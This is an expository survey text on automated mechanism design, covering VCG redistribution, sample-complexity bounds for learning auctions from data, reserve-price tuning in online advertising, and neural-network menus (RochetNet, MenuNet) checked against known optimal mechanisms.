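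Linear rules are also not enough for shared projects, such as the bridge in Conitzer and Sandholm's experiment, where the optimal redistribution rule is not linear even with three people. In 2012 Naroditskiy and colleagues derived an upper limit on the share of the best possible welfare that a rule can guarantee. The limit is 2/3 for three people and rises towards 1 as the group grows. They conjectured that the limits can be reached, but found an optimal rule only for three people.

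In *Worst-Case VCG Redistribution Mechanism Design Based on the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Guo represented the payment rule by a neural network, used mixed integer programming to find the reports that violated the constraints most, and trained the network on them. According to *Asymptotically Optimal Public Project Redistribution without Bounded Precision* (Guo, 2026), training combined with exact checks has produced optimal rules for up to five people. The checks also showed that estimates based on sampled worst cases had been substantially too favourable.

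For large groups, Guo proved by hand that the guaranteed share can approach 1. The best earlier guarantee for arbitrary real values approached only 1/2. An ideal rebate would depend on how far the group's total value falls short of the cost, but a person's rebate cannot use that person's own report. The new rule replaces the missing report with reports drawn from the other members and averages over the draws. It then estimates the error of this estimate in the same way, then the error of that correction, and so on. A small extra charge, which also ignores the person's own report, covers the remaining error and prevents a deficit. The rule does not guarantee that everyone gains by taking part. With $n$ people, the guaranteed share falls short of 1 by an amount at most proportional to $1/\log\log n$, which shrinks very slowly. Even for a million people, $\log\log n$ is only about 2.6.

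## Choosing a mechanism from samples: reserve prices and error bounds

A seller who wants revenue needs information about the bidders' values, which the redistribution rules did not require because they guarantee a share of the payments whatever the values are. In the searches described so far, she either knew the distribution of values or could draw unlimited samples from it. In practice she usually has only records of past bids. Even if those bids are honest, a mechanism's average revenue on them can differ from its expected revenue on new bids. Learning theory, which studies how well conclusions from a sample carry over to the population, provides bounds on this difference.

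### Four past buyers

Suppose a seller meets one buyer at a time, and her last four buyers valued the item at 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9. She needs to check only these four values as prices, because raising any other price to the next recorded value loses none of the recorded sales.

| Price | Sales | Average revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4 of 4 | 0.200 |
| 0.5 | 3 of 4 | 0.375 |
| 0.6 | 2 of 4 | 0.300 |
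| 0.9 | 1 of 4 | 0.225 |

A price of 0.5 has the highest average revenue in the sample, 0.375. If values are uniform on $[0,1]$, this is the optimal price, but its expected revenue is only 0.25. The sample average is higher partly by luck, since three of the four buyers happened to be willing to pay 0.5. There is also a systematic bias, because choosing the price with the highest sample average tends to select one whose average exceeds its expected revenue.

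If she had been less lucky and recorded values of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.95, the best price on the sample would have been 0.95, with an average revenue of 0.2375. On the whole population, that price earns 0.0475. The difference, 0.19, is the generalisation error. A single high value can cause an error this large because only one recorded sale supports a price at the top of the sample.

A bad sample costs the seller revenue but breaks neither guarantee.

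### How much data a single item needs

If the seller knows nothing about the distribution, no number of samples is enough. *The Sample Complexity of Revenue Maximization* (Cole and Roughgarden, 2015) gives the example of a buyer whose value is $M^2$ with probability $1/M$ and otherwise zero. The best price is $M^2$, which earns $M$ on average. If $M$ is 1,000, a sample of 100 buyers is all zeros about 90 percent of the time, and the seller cannot tell from it that she should charge a million.

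Cole and Roughgarden therefore assume that a bidder's virtual value rises with its value at no less than some fixed positive rate, which limits how much revenue can come from very rare, very high values. The seller has $m$ samples from the value distribution of each of $k$ bidders, whose values are independent but may have different distributions. She runs Myerson's optimal auction as if the samples were the true distributions. This can go wrong in the same way as the price of 0.95, so they leave out the very highest samples. They prove that the auction then earns at least a fraction $1-\epsilon$ of the optimal revenue, provided $m$ is a large enough polynomial in $k$ and $1/\epsilon$.

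They also prove that, for any method, the number of samples needed must grow at least polynomially with the number of bidders. The difficulty comes from bids higher than any on record. Suppose each bidder's values have an unknown maximum. A bid at the maximum has a virtual value equal to the bid itself, because there are no higher types on whom the seller could lose money. If the maximum is higher, the same bid has a much lower virtual value. The seller cannot tell from the record which case she is in, and in the examples behind the proof, bids above the record bring in most of the revenue.

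Rough approximations need much less data, because most of the samples are needed to gain the last few percent of optimal revenue. When all bidders share one regular distribution, the number of samples needed depends only on $\epsilon$. One sample per bidder is enough to guarantee a quarter of the optimal revenue. With one buyer whose value is uniform on $[0,1]$, a seller who posts one sampled value as the price earns $\int_0^1 p(1-p)\,dp = 1/6$ on average, which is two thirds of the optimum.

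*The Pseudo-Dimension of Near-Optimal Auctions* (Morgenstern and Roughgarden, 2015) uses a class of auctions whose complexity the seller can adjust. In a $t$-level auction, each bidder has $t$ thresholds, and its level is the number that its bid reaches. The bidder at the highest level wins, with a fixed order to break ties, and pays the lowest bid that would still have won.

Take the earlier example of two bidders whose values are uniform on $[0,100]$ and $[0,200]$. Let the first bidder's thresholds be 50, 70 and 90, and the second's 100, 120 and 140. Both sets correspond to virtual values of 0, 40 and 80. At values of 80 and 120, both bidders reach two thresholds. If ties go to the first bidder, it wins and pays 70, as in Myerson's auction. At values of 80 and 135, the first bidder still wins, although the second now has the higher virtual value. More thresholds make such mistakes rarer,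 but the seller has to estimate each one from the same data. If values lie between 1 and $H$, about $H/\epsilon$ thresholds per bidder are enough for some auction in the class to earn a share $1-\epsilon$ of the optimal revenue.

### Pseudo-dimension and the error bound

To see how the size of a class affects the error, start with one fixed mechanism whose revenue always lies between 0 and $U$. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, says that its average over $N$ independent past profiles misses its expected revenue by more than $\epsilon$ with probability at most $2e^{-2N\epsilon^2/U^2}$. If the class contains $K$ mechanisms, the probability that any of them misses by more than $\epsilon$ is at most $K$ times as large. Setting this equal to a small number $\delta$ and solving for $\epsilon$ gives

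$$\epsilon = U\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2K/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

Suppose buyers' values lie between 0 and 1 and we have data on 10,000 past buyers. With 100 candidate prices, there is a 95 percent probability that the average revenue at every price is within about 0.020 of its true mean. With 10,000 candidate prices, this margin rises only to 0.025.

A class with a continuous price contains infinitely many mechanisms, but many of them behave alike on the sample. Pseudo-dimension measures how varied their behaviour can be. Suppose each profile in a set of type profiles has a revenue target. The class shatters the set if, for every way of dividing it into two groups, some mechanism in the class meets the target on every profile in the first group and falls short on every profile in the second. The pseudo-dimension is the size of the largest set that the class can shatter for some choice of targets.

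The pseudo-dimension of a posted price for one buyer is 2. Two buyers can be shattered when one has value 0.5 and a revenue target of 0.2, and the other has value 0.8 and a target of 0.4. A price of 0.1 misses both targets, 0.3 meets only the first, 0.45 meets both, and 0.6 meets only the second because it exceeds the first buyer's value. Shattering three buyers would take eight patterns of met and missed targets, but there are at most six. As the price rises from zero, each target changes from missed to met at most once and back at most once, so the pattern changes at most six times. That gives at most seven patterns, and the first and last are the same because every target is missed.

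If the pseudo-dimension is $d$, the number of patterns on $N$ profiles grows roughly like $N^d$ instead of $2^N$. Using this number in place of $K$ gives an error of about $U\sqrt{d\ln N/N}$. A sharper argument by Pollard removes the logarithm. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every mechanism in the class has an error of at most a constant times

$$U\sqrt{\frac{d}{N}} + U\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{N}}.$$

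Halving the error takes four times as much data, and so does keeping the error fixed when $d$ is four times as large.

Morgenstern and Roughgarden show that $t$-level auctions with $n$ bidders have a pseudo-dimension of order $nt\log(nt)$, so with $H/\epsilon$ thresholds per bidder, about $nH^3/\epsilon^3$ samples are enough, up to logarithmic factors. They bound how much data the seller needs but do not give a fast algorithm for finding the best auction on that data.

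Because the bound covers every mechanism in the class at once, it holds however the search is done. The mechanism with the best average on the sample has an expected revenue within $2\epsilon$ of the best in the class. If the search stops short of the best average by $\rho$, as hill climbing over affine maximisers did, the expected revenue of the mechanism it finds is within $2\epsilon + \rho$ of the best in the class.

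### Counting the pieces

Researchers in machine learning often bound a class's complexity by showing that similar parameters give similar results. This approach fails for auctions because a slightly higher price can lose the whole sale. In *A General Theory of Sample Complexity for Multi-Item Profit Maximization*, Balcan, Sandholm and Vitercik (2018) found that many mechanism classes share a structure that can be used instead: for any fixed profile of values, revenue is piecewise linear in the parameters.

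One of their examples is a two-part tariff, in which a buyer pays an entry fee and then a price per unit, as at a gym with a joining fee and a monthly charge. Suppose a buyer values one, two, three and four units at 6, 9, 11 and 12. With an entry fee of 2 and a unit price of 2.5, the buyer takes two units and pays 7. If the seller raises the fee, revenue rises by the same amount until the fee reaches 4 and the buyer pays 9. Above 4, the buyer buys nothing and revenue drops to zero. On a plot of the fee against the unit price, straight lines separate the regions where the buyer takes different quantities. Inside each region, revenue is a linear function of the fee and the price. With four units, the buyer has five options, including buying nothing, so ten lines are enough, one for each pair of options.

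Now suppose that a class has $d$ parameters and that, for each profile, $t$ hyperplanes (lines, when $d = 2$) separate the regions where revenue is linear. Draw the hyperplanes for $N$ profiles in the same parameter space. These $Nt$ hyperplanes make at most roughly $(Nt)^d$ regions. Within a region, each profile's revenue is linear, so one more hyperplane separates the parameters that meet its target from those that miss it. These $N$ extra cuts divide each region into at most roughly $N^d$ pieces, and the pattern of met and missed targets is the same throughout each piece. To shatter the profiles, the class must produce $2^N$ patterns, so

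$$2^N \le (Nt)^d \cdot N^d.$$

The left side grows much faster than the right, so $N$ is at most of order $d\log(dt)$, which bounds the pseudo-dimension.

The bound depends on the number of hyperplanes only through its logarithm, so a class with exponentially many pieces can still need little data if it has few parameters. Tang and Sandholm's auctions, which combine item reserve prices with one bonus for selling everything to the same bidder, have about $n4^m$ hyperplanes for $n$ bidders and $m$ items, but only $m+1$ parameters. Their pseudo-dimension grows roughly as $m^2$.

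The table applies the theorem to several classes. The last column leaves out logarithmic factors and a common factor of $(U/\epsilon)^2$.

| Mechanism class | Parameters | Samples that are enough |
|---|---|---|
| One price per item, additive bidders | $m$ | $m$ |
| A price per item for each additive bidder | $nm$ | $nm$ |
| Menu of $\ell$ lotteries for one additive buyer | $\ell(m+1)$ | $\ell m$ |
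| Item reserves and one bundling bonus | $m+1$ | $m^2$ |
| VVCA | $n2^m + n$ | $n^2 m 2^m$ |
| Affine maximiser with a bonus for every allocation | $(n+1)^m + n$ | $nm(n+1)^m$ |

The last two classes need an extra step, because their payments are divided by the bidders' weights and so are not linear in the parameters. Balcan and colleagues rewrite revenue as a linear function of a larger set of parameters.

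The bounds in the last two rows grow exponentially with the number of items, and a better proof could not change this. *Sample Complexity of Automated Mechanism Design* (Balcan, Sandholm and Vitercik, 2016) had already shown that a guarantee covering every auction in the class takes at least on the order of $2^m$ samples for VVCAs and $n^m$ for affine maximisers with equal weights. The full class of affine maximisers needs at least as many as the equal-weight class. With three bidders and ten items, $n^m$ is 59,049, and each further item triples it.

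These lower bounds are for the worst distribution and the least reliable auction in the class, so a particular search may succeed with less data. They also matter less when the seller knows the distribution and can generate samples, as Likhodedov and Sandholm did, because each extra sample then takes only computing time. But with real bidders, the seller may never have enough data. The problem also extends beyond affine maximisers. Dughmi and colleagues showed that for a single buyer who wants only one of $m$ items and whose values may be correlated, a seller needs on the order of $2^m$ samples to guarantee even a fixed fraction of the optimal revenue.

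A designer can reduce the requirement by allowing bonuses for only a small set of allocations; the bound then grows with the size of that set. She can also use the data to choose how complex the mechanism should be. Suppose the best auctions in three nested classes earn average revenues of 1.00, 1.08 and 1.12 on the sample, and the error bounds for the classes are 0.05, 0.08 and 0.15. Subtracting the bounds gives guaranteed revenues of 0.95, 1.00 and 0.97, so she chooses the second auction, although the third has the highest sample average. Balcan and colleagues call this method structural profit maximisation.

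Assumptions about the distribution can also reduce the number of samples needed. If bidders are additive and their values for different items are independent, the number of samples needed to set one price per item depends on the number of items only through the maximum revenue $U$. Pseudo-dimension cannot show this because it ignores how likely each profile is. Consider $m$ buyers who each value a different single item at 3 and the rest at 0. Pricing each item at either 0 or 2 can produce any combination of revenues of 0 and 2 from these buyers, so the pseudo-dimension is at least $m$. Balcan and colleagues instead use Rademacher complexity, which depends on the distribution.

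The counting argument also works outside auctions. *How much data is sufficient to learn high-performing algorithms* (2019) derives the same revenue bounds from a general theory of tuning an algorithm's parameters on sample problems.

### Reserve prices in online advertising

Online advertising supplies enough data for such methods, with millions of auctions a day. The parameter companies usually tune is the reserve price.

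Even in this simple class, a seller who sets a separate reserve for each bidder must also choose when to apply the reserves. Suppose one bidder bids 10 and has a reserve of 12, while another bids 8 and has a reserve of 5. A "lazy" auction first finds the highest bidder and then applies that bidder's reserve, so the item goes unsold. An "eager" auction first removes everyone below their reserve, so the second bidder wins and pays 5. Both rules are strategyproof. *A Field Guide to Personalized Reserve Prices* (Paes Leme, Pál and Vassilvitskii, 2016) shows that eager reserves always lead to higher welfare, but finding the best ones is NP-complete and simple experiments on live traffic give wrong answers. Lazy reserves are easy to optimise and test because each one matters only when its bidder has the highest bid, so the seller can set them separately.

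*Reserve Prices in Internet Advertising Auctions* (Ostrovsky and Schwarz, 2009) describes how Yahoo chose new reserve prices for its 2008 search experiment, an early large test. For each keyword, Yahoo assumed that advertisers' values followed a lognormal distribution. It simulated equilibrium bids for many versions of this distribution and kept the one that best matched the observed number of bidders and the average and spread of their bids. It then computed Myerson's reserve for that distribution. The old reserve was 10 cents a click for every keyword. The median estimated optimal reserve was 20 cents, and the estimate was 72 cents or more for a tenth of the keywords.

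Reserves matter more in these auctions than in single-item auctions because a search page has several advertising positions. Ostrovsky and Schwarz give an example with two bidders, values uniform on $[0,1]$, and a second position that attracts 0.7 times as many clicks as the first. Without a reserve, each bidder gets at least 0.7 clicks for free and competes only for the other 0.3, so expected revenue is $0.3 \cdot 1/3 = 0.1$. A reserve of 1/2 raises expected revenue to 0.475. In the experiment, revenue rose most for keywords with many searches, few bidders and a high estimated optimal reserve.

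The gain also depends on what the reserve replaces. *Optimizing Reserve Prices in Display Advertising Auctions* reports a field experiment in which reserves raised a major publisher's revenue by 35 percent compared with no reserve. Advertisers there appeared to need a minimum number of impressions (showings of an advertisement), and taking this into account when setting reserves added nine percentage points.

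*Optimizing Floors in First Price Auctions* (Alcobendas, Diaz and colleagues, 2023) describes an automated system that Yahoo later built to replace reserves set by hand. By then, Yahoo's exchange charged winners their own bids. The system therefore measured how bids responded to the reserve, since it could not treat bids as bidders' values. Yahoo set random reserves on 1 percent of its traffic and used seven days of the resulting data to fit a curve giving the distribution of each bidder's bids at each reserve. Every day, a solver found the reserves with the highest expected revenue for each advertising position, counting what Yahoo could earn by passing unsold impressions to Google's exchange.

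Contracts with large bidders limited the search by barring Yahoo from using their bids from the same day and requiring equal reserves for all bidders of the same type. Each position therefore had two reserves, one for ordinary bidders and one for other exchanges that bid for their own customers. For one position in November 2022, these were \$0.88 and \$1.15 per thousand impressions.

Yahoo measured the effect by comparing 5 percent of its traffic under the new reserves with 5 percent under the old ones. In the third quarter of 2022, total revenue from display advertising was 1.27 percent higher under the new reserves. Yahoo's own exchange sold 13.9 percent fewer impressions at prices 16.6 percent higher, so its revenue rose by only 0.41 percent. Revenue from Google's exchange rose by 64 percent. These figures imply that about two thirds of the gain came from impressions that Yahoo's exchange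 no longer sold. For video advertising, Alcobendas and colleagues estimate a gain of 2.5 percent a year.

These are modest percentages of a very large business. They come from tuning one or two numbers per auction. Curry and colleagues knew of no important auction designed with the more general methods of automated mechanism design.

### Bidders who come back

The bounds assume that the sample contains bidders' true values. Strategyproofness ensures this if each bidder takes part once, but a bidder who returns may misreport to influence what the seller learns.

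Two sales that are each strategyproof may not be strategyproof together if the bids in the first determine the price in the second. Suppose the four buyers from the beginning of this section will all return tomorrow, and the seller will then charge the price that does best on today's bids. If they all bid honestly, tomorrow's price is 0.5. If the buyer with value 0.9 bids 0.34 instead, the recorded bids are 0.2, 0.34, 0.5 and 0.6, and the average revenues at these prices are 0.2, 0.255, 0.25 and 0.15. Tomorrow's price falls to 0.34, which saves this buyer 0.16. As long as today's price is no higher than 0.34, the buyer still buys today at the same price.

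Cole and Roughgarden rule this out by assuming that the seller gets her samples "for free".

A seller who faces the same buyer every day can do best by committing in advance to ignore the buyer's past behaviour. Suppose the buyer's value is drawn once from the uniform distribution on $[0,1]$ and never changes, and the two are equally patient. The series of sales is then equivalent to selling one item in parts, so Myerson's theorem applies. No pricing scheme that the buyer can foresee earns more than 1/4 a day on average, and a fixed price of 1/2 earns that much.

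With several bidders, the seller can compute each bidder's reserve from the other bidders' records. A bidder then can't influence its own reserve, just as it couldn't influence its own rebate in the redistribution rules. With eager reserves, it could still bid too high now to raise its rivals' reserves and exclude them from later auctions. Lazy reserves remove this incentive, because a rival's reserve never affects whether the bidder wins or what it pays. But using only the other bidders' records means ignoring a bidder's own history, which the seller most needs if the bidders' distributions differ.

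A large sample also helps, because one bid among $N$ changes the average revenue of any price by at most $U/N$ and so can change the chosen price only when two prices nearly tie. The seller can handle near ties by adding a little random noise to the averages before picking the highest, so that no single bid has much effect on the probability that any given price is chosen. This method borrows from differential privacy, which limits how much one person's data can affect a published result. Waiting longer before using the data helps only if bidders are impatient.

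Even when buyers are honest, the seller's data can be misleading, because what she observes depends on the mechanism she runs. A posted price shows only how many buyers are willing to pay it. Suppose 60 percent of buyers would pay about 1 and the rest about 3. A price of 1 earns 1 per buyer, and a price of 3 earns 1.2. A seller who charges 1 and tries slightly higher prices sees her revenue fall to about 0.4, so she goes back to 1. In *Stable Mechanisms*, Feng and Liu (2026) study when the data that a mechanism generates justify keeping it. They call a mechanism robustly stable if the data still justify keeping it after small leaks of accurate information about the distribution. A posted price is robustly stable exactly when it is a local maximum of revenue, so a poor price can last indefinitely. For regular distributions, only optimal prices are robustly stable. A seller can avoid getting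 stuck at a poor price by trying a wide range of prices on a small share of sales, as Yahoo did.

### The move to first-price auctions

Between 2018 and 2020, most large advertising exchanges switched from second-price rules to first-price rules, under which the winner pays its own bid. The industry with the most auction data thus largely abandoned strategyproofness, which the theory in this section relies on.

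Trust was one argument for the change to first-price auctions. In a second-price auction with bids of 3 and 1, the winner should pay 1, but a dishonest exchange could charge 2.90 because the winner cannot see the other bid. In AdExchanger's *Auction Theory Ph.D.s Share Five Things*, the economist Shengwu Li points out that a first-price auction leaves the auctioneer no secret way to raise the price. A second-price auction is strategyproof only if the seller follows the announced rule. This is harder to check when a program recomputes the reserve every day, since bidders cannot easily tell whether the seller set it before or after seeing their bids.

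Reserve prices are still useful after the switch to first-price auctions. With two bidders and uniform values, a first-price auction with a reserve of 1/2 also earns 5/12 in equilibrium. But the seller can no longer treat bids as values, and inferring values by assuming equilibrium is risky. Goke, Weintraub and Mastromonaco (2021) found that after a change of format, bidders at first lowered their bids too little for equilibrium, and that prices then fell as bidders learned. Alcobendas and Zeithammer (2023), in *Slim Shading in Ad Auctions*, also found that bids fell after a switch, but by less than the actual competition warranted. A seller who assumed equilibrium would have overestimated the values behind such bids.

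Yahoo's system directly estimates how bids respond to reserves, so it doesn't need to infer bidders' values. This works for a parameter that the seller can safely vary on live traffic, but it would be hard with thousands of bonuses. The estimates also capture only the short-run response. Alcobendas and colleagues acknowledge that higher prices may change how bidders behave on Yahoo in the long run, and that their experiment could not measure this.

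Another approach is to compute the equilibrium under each candidate rule. In *Scalable Neural Incentive Design with Parameterized Mean-Field Approximation*, Corecco, Thoma and colleagues (2025) do this for sequences of auctions with many similar bidders. They replace the individual bidders with a continuous population, which makes the equilibrium much easier to compute. The resulting error shrinks like one over the square root of the number of bidders. A program then computes how changing each parameter of the rule would affect the seller's revenue, accounting for how bidders would change their strategies. In simulations, which assume that bidders play the computed equilibrium, the rules it found earned substantially more than first-price auctions.

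A seller can also use samples to check how far bidders are from equilibrium. *Verifying Approximate Equilibrium in Auctions* (2024) extends the piece-counting method of Balcan and colleagues from the seller's revenue to a bidder's utility. The extension bounds the error in estimating from samples how much a bidder could gain by changing its strategy.

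## Menus for a single buyer: learned mechanisms that match known optima

A seller with several items and a single buyer can ensure truthfulness just by posting a menu, but choosing the entries and prices is much harder. *Hallucinating Flows for Optimal Mechanisms* (2025) notes that closed-form optimal mechanisms for several items are rare and largely confined to one buyer. The few solved cases make good tests because researchers can compare a learned menu with the optimal one entry by entry. Small neural networks have come very close to the known optima. In some settings without a known answer, they have also led to menus that people then proved optimal.

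### Rochet's characterisation

Suppose an additive buyer values $m$ items at $v = (v_1, \dots, v_m)$. A mechanism gives the buyer item $k$ with probability $g_k(v)$ and charges $p(v)$, so an honest buyer's utility is

$$u(v) = g(v)\cdot v - p(v).$$

Jean-Charles Rochet showed in 1987 that a single-buyer mechanism is strategyproof exactly when the buyer's utility $u$ is convex and its slopes are the allocation probabilities, so $\partial u/\partial v_k = g_k(v) \in [0,1]$ wherever the slope exists. For example, if a seller posts a price of 1/2 for one item, the buyer's utility is zero up to a value of 1/2 and then rises with a slope of 1.

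A strategyproof mechanism has a convex $u$. A buyer of type $v$ who reports $v'$ gets $g(v')\cdot v - p(v')$, which is linear in $v$ for each fixed $v'$. Reporting truthfully is optimal, so $u$ is the maximum of these linear functions over all reports $v'$, and a maximum of linear functions is convex.

For the converse, take a convex function $u$ with slopes between 0 and 1, and define the mechanism by $g(v) = \nabla u(v)$ and $p(v) = \nabla u(v)\cdot v - u(v)$. A convex function never falls below its tangents, so

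$$u(v) \;\ge\; u(v') + \nabla u(v')\cdot(v - v') \;=\; g(v')\cdot v - p(v').$$

The right-hand side is what type $v$ would get by reporting $v'$, so lying never helps. Individual rationality requires only that $u$ is never negative.

A menu satisfies all of these conditions automatically. If entry $j$ offers the items with probabilities $w_j$ at a price $t_j$, the buyer's utility is

$$u(v) = \max\Big\{0,\ \max_j\,(w_j\cdot v - t_j)\Big\}.$$

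The zero comes from a menu entry that gives the buyer nothing and charges nothing, so the buyer never loses by participating. Any strategyproof mechanism for a single buyer can be written as a menu, because the seller can list every combination of outcome and price that some report would lead to and let the buyer choose. This list may be infinite, and in some settings the optimal menu has infinitely many entries.

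### RochetNet

Dütting and colleagues turned this formula into a neural network, RochetNet, whose parameters are the probabilities and prices of 1,000 menu entries. Training works as follows:

1. The program starts with random entries. It passes each probability through a sigmoid function, which keeps it between 0 and 1.
2. It takes a batch of 128 valuations from a sample of 640,000.
3. For each valuation, it computes the utility of every entry and the payment from the entry the buyer would choose.
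4. It changes all the probabilities and prices slightly in the direction that raises the average payment, and then moves on to the next batch.

As with the learned affine maximisers, a softmax replaces the exact choice of an entry during training. Its weights depend on the buyer's utilities multiplied by 1,000. An entry whose utility is 0.01 higher than another's gets more than 99.99 percent of their combined weight, while a difference of 0.001 gives it about 73 percent. After training, the buyer chooses the entry with the highest utility, so both guarantees hold.

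The network also works for a unit-demand buyer, who wants only one item, if the probabilities in each menu entry add up to at most 1. Each experiment below took less than ten minutes.

### MenuNet

Shen, Tang and Zuo (2019), in *Automated Mechanism Design via Neural Networks*, developed a similar method, usually called MenuNet, without using Rochet's theorem. They represented the seller and the buyer as separate networks. The seller's network produces the menu, whose last entry is fixed to give the buyer nothing and charge nothing. The buyer's network, which is not trained, takes the menu and computes what the buyer would choose.

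A designer can replace the second network with another model of the buyer, including one fitted to records of real choices. Shen and colleagues added one term to the buyer network to model a buyer who values the two items together at more than the sum of their separate values. The menu is strategyproof only if the buyer model picks the entry the buyer actually prefers. If the model describes a buyer who makes mistakes, the menu will be tuned to those mistakes.

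MenuNet also replaces random samples with a grid of valuations and weights each grid point by its probability. This makes correlated values as easy to handle as independent ones. Unlike the grids in the linear programs, this one does not weaken the guarantees, because a buyer whose values lie between grid points still picks its favourite menu entry. A coarse grid only makes the revenue estimate less accurate. Shen and colleagues computed the final revenues directly from the menu, without the grid. The drawback is again the grid's size. With 100 levels per item, two items need 10,000 points and three need a million.

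### The best menu for two uniform items

The standard test has one additive buyer and two items with independent values uniform on $[0,1]$. If the seller sells the items separately, the best price for each is 1/2, and she earns $2 \cdot 1/4 = 0.5$ in expectation.

Suppose the seller offers the items only as a bundle, at a price $b$ no higher than 1. The buyer refuses when the two values sum to less than $b$, which has probability $b^2/2$. Revenue is therefore $b - b^3/2$, which is largest at $b = \sqrt{6}/3 \approx 0.816$, where the seller earns $2\sqrt6/9$, or about 0.544. Bundling helps because the sum of two values varies less, relative to its average, than either value alone. The bundle sells two thirds of the time, compared with half the time for each item sold separately.

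The optimal menu, which Manelli and Vincent found in 2006, combines the two approaches. It offers either item for 2/3, or both for $(4 - \sqrt2)/3$, about 0.862. A buyer with values of 0.75 and 0.05 would refuse the bundle at 0.816 but now pays 2/3 for the first item. The seller can also charge more for the bundle, because some buyers who refuse it will still buy one item.

To check the revenue, note that the step from one item to both costs $0.862 - 0.667 = 0.195$. A buyer takes only the first item when its value is at least 2/3 and the second item's value is below 0.195, which has probability $0.195/3 = 0.065$. The same holds for the second item. The buyer takes nothing with probability exactly 1/3 and both items with the remaining probability, 0.536. In total, the seller earns

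$$0.130 \cdot 0.667 + 0.536 \cdot 0.862 \approx 0.549.$$

The optimal menu earns less than one percent more revenue than selling only the bundle. A network that found only the bundle would therefore earn nearly optimal revenue, so it also matters whether the learned menu has the right entries.

### Five known optima

Dütting and colleagues tested RochetNet on this setting and four others. In the second row, item A has the wider range of values. In the third row, the two values are drawn uniformly from the triangle with corners $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, so a high value for one item rules out a high value for the other.

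| Buyer and values | Who found the optimum | Optimal menu | Optimal revenue | RochetNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive, both uniform on [0,1] | Manelli and Vincent, 2006 | Either item for 0.667, both for 0.862 | 0.550 | 0.550 |
| Additive, A uniform on [4,16], B on [4,7] | Daskalakis, Deckelbaum and Tzamos, 2017 | B and a half chance of A for 8, both for 12 | 9.781 | 9.779 |
| Additive, uniform on a triangle | Haghpanah and Hartline, 2015 | Both for 0.577 | 0.388 | 0.388 |
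| Unit-demand, both uniform on [0,1] | Pavlov, 2011 | Choice of one item for 0.577 | 0.384 | 0.384 |
| Unit-demand, both uniform on [2,3] | Pavlov, 2011 | Choice of one item for 2.28, coin toss between them for 2.12 | 2.137 | 2.136 |

RochetNet came within 0.05 percent of the optimal revenue in every row. On the second, AMenuNet, the network for affine maximisers, had earned 9.622.

The revenue columns are estimates from 10,000 random valuations, so not every digit is meaningful. The first optimal menu earns 0.549 in expectation and the second earns 9.778, both slightly less than the table shows. The third and fourth rows have the same true optimum, about 0.385, because the bundle in the third setting has exactly the same distribution of values as the buyer's favourite item in the fourth. The difference between 0.388 and 0.384 is therefore sampling noise. Comparing the two revenue columns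 is more reliable if both use the same test valuations.

Dütting and colleagues also compared the allocation rules by plotting each item's learned allocation probability for all pairs of values and drawing the optimal rule's borders on top. The learned regions closely followed those borders, including in settings where the optimal menu contains a lottery. Their borders were sharper than those of RegretNet, which earned similar revenue but with a small amount of regret. The match is close partly because all five optima are short menus, which RochetNet can represent exactly.

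No optimum was known for ten items uniform on $[0,1]$. Giannakopoulos and Koutsoupias (2014), in *Duality and Optimality of Auctions for Uniform Distributions*, had derived exact solutions for up to six items. RochetNet earned 3.459, against 3.457 for the best bundle price and 2.495 for separate sales. With this many items, the total value is fairly predictable, so a single bundle price leaves little to gain. The 0.002 difference is too small to show whether the learned menu is better than the bundle.

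### A conjecture about pentagons

Under the optimal menu for two items with values uniform on $[0,1]$, the buyer takes nothing when both values are below 2/3 and their sum is below 0.862. This region of zero utility is a pentagon on a plot of the two values. Daskalakis, Deckelbaum and Tzamos conjectured in 2013 that the region has this shape whenever an additive buyer's two values are independent and uniform, whatever their ranges.

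Dütting and colleagues used RochetNet to test the conjecture on various distributions. The learned regions were all pentagons, counting degenerate ones with some sides of zero length. For example, the region in the second row of the table is a triangle with corners at $(4,4)$, $(8,4)$ and $(4,6)$.

An experiment like this could refute the conjecture with a clear counterexample, but it cannot prove it. A tiny side could also be invisible in a plot of a learned menu. Theorists could already check this family of distributions more directly, because Thirumulanathan, Sundaresan and Narahari (2016), in *Optimal Mechanism for Selling Two Items to a Single Buyer*, had derived an explicit solution for values uniform on any rectangle.

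### From a learned menu to a proof

Shen and colleagues proved that some of their learned menus had the optimal form. They first tested MenuNet on problems with known optima, where the buyer's value for one item was uniform on $[0,1]$ and for the other uniform on $[0,c]$, using five values of $c$. Its menus earned more than 99.998 percent of the optimal revenue in all five cases.

They then looked at values uniform on the triangle $v_1/c + v_2 \le 1$, where $c$ is at least 1. The learned menus suggested a formula with two cases. If $c$ is at most 4/3, the seller should offer only the bundle, at a price of $\sqrt{c/3}$. If $c$ is larger, she should offer

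- the second item and a $1/c$ chance of the first, for 2/3;
- both items, for $\dfrac{2c - \sqrt{c(c-1)}}{3}$.

For $c = 2$, the prices are 0.667 and 0.862, and revenue is about 0.549. These match the Manelli-Vincent menu because it is the same menu in other coordinates. If $h$ is the higher and $l$ the lower of two values uniform on $[0,1]$, the pair $(2l,\ h-l)$ is uniform on this triangle. The lottery is then worth $h$ to the buyer and the bundle is worth $h + l$. Without lotteries, the best menu that MenuNet found for $c = 2$ earns 0.14 percent less.

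The proof uses a duality theory from *Strong Duality for a Multiple-Good Monopolist* by Daskalakis, Deckelbaum and Tzamos (2017). The simplest example is again two items uniform on $[0,1]$. By Rochet's theorem, expected revenue is the average of $\nabla u(v)\cdot v - u(v)$. Integrating by parts removes the slopes:

$$\text{revenue} = \int_0^1 u(1,y)\,dy + \int_0^1 u(x,1)\,dx - 3\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 u(x,y)\,dx\,dy.$$

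Revenue is therefore a weighted integral of the buyer's utility, with a total weight of 1 spread along each of the two upper edges of the square and −3 spread evenly over the interior. Adding a weight of 1 at the origin makes the weights sum to zero and cannot lower the expression, because $u(0,0)$ is never negative.

Now pair each bit of negative weight, at some point $v'$, with an equal bit of positive weight at some point $v$. The pair contributes $u(v) - u(v')$. The slopes of $u$ lie between 0 and 1, so this is at most

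$$\max(0,\, v_1 - v_1') + \max(0,\, v_2 - v_2').$$

Adding up these limits over all pairs gives a number that no strategyproof mechanism can exceed. A menu is optimal if its utility function reaches the limit on every pair.

For the Manelli-Vincent menu, the pairs stay within the regions where the buyer makes the same choice:

- Where the buyer takes nothing, all the weight pairs with the origin. Both utilities are zero, and so is the limit.
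- Where the buyer takes only the first item, each point pairs with the point directly to its right on the edge of the square. Utility rises with a slope of 1 along the way, so it reaches the limit. The same works vertically for the second item.
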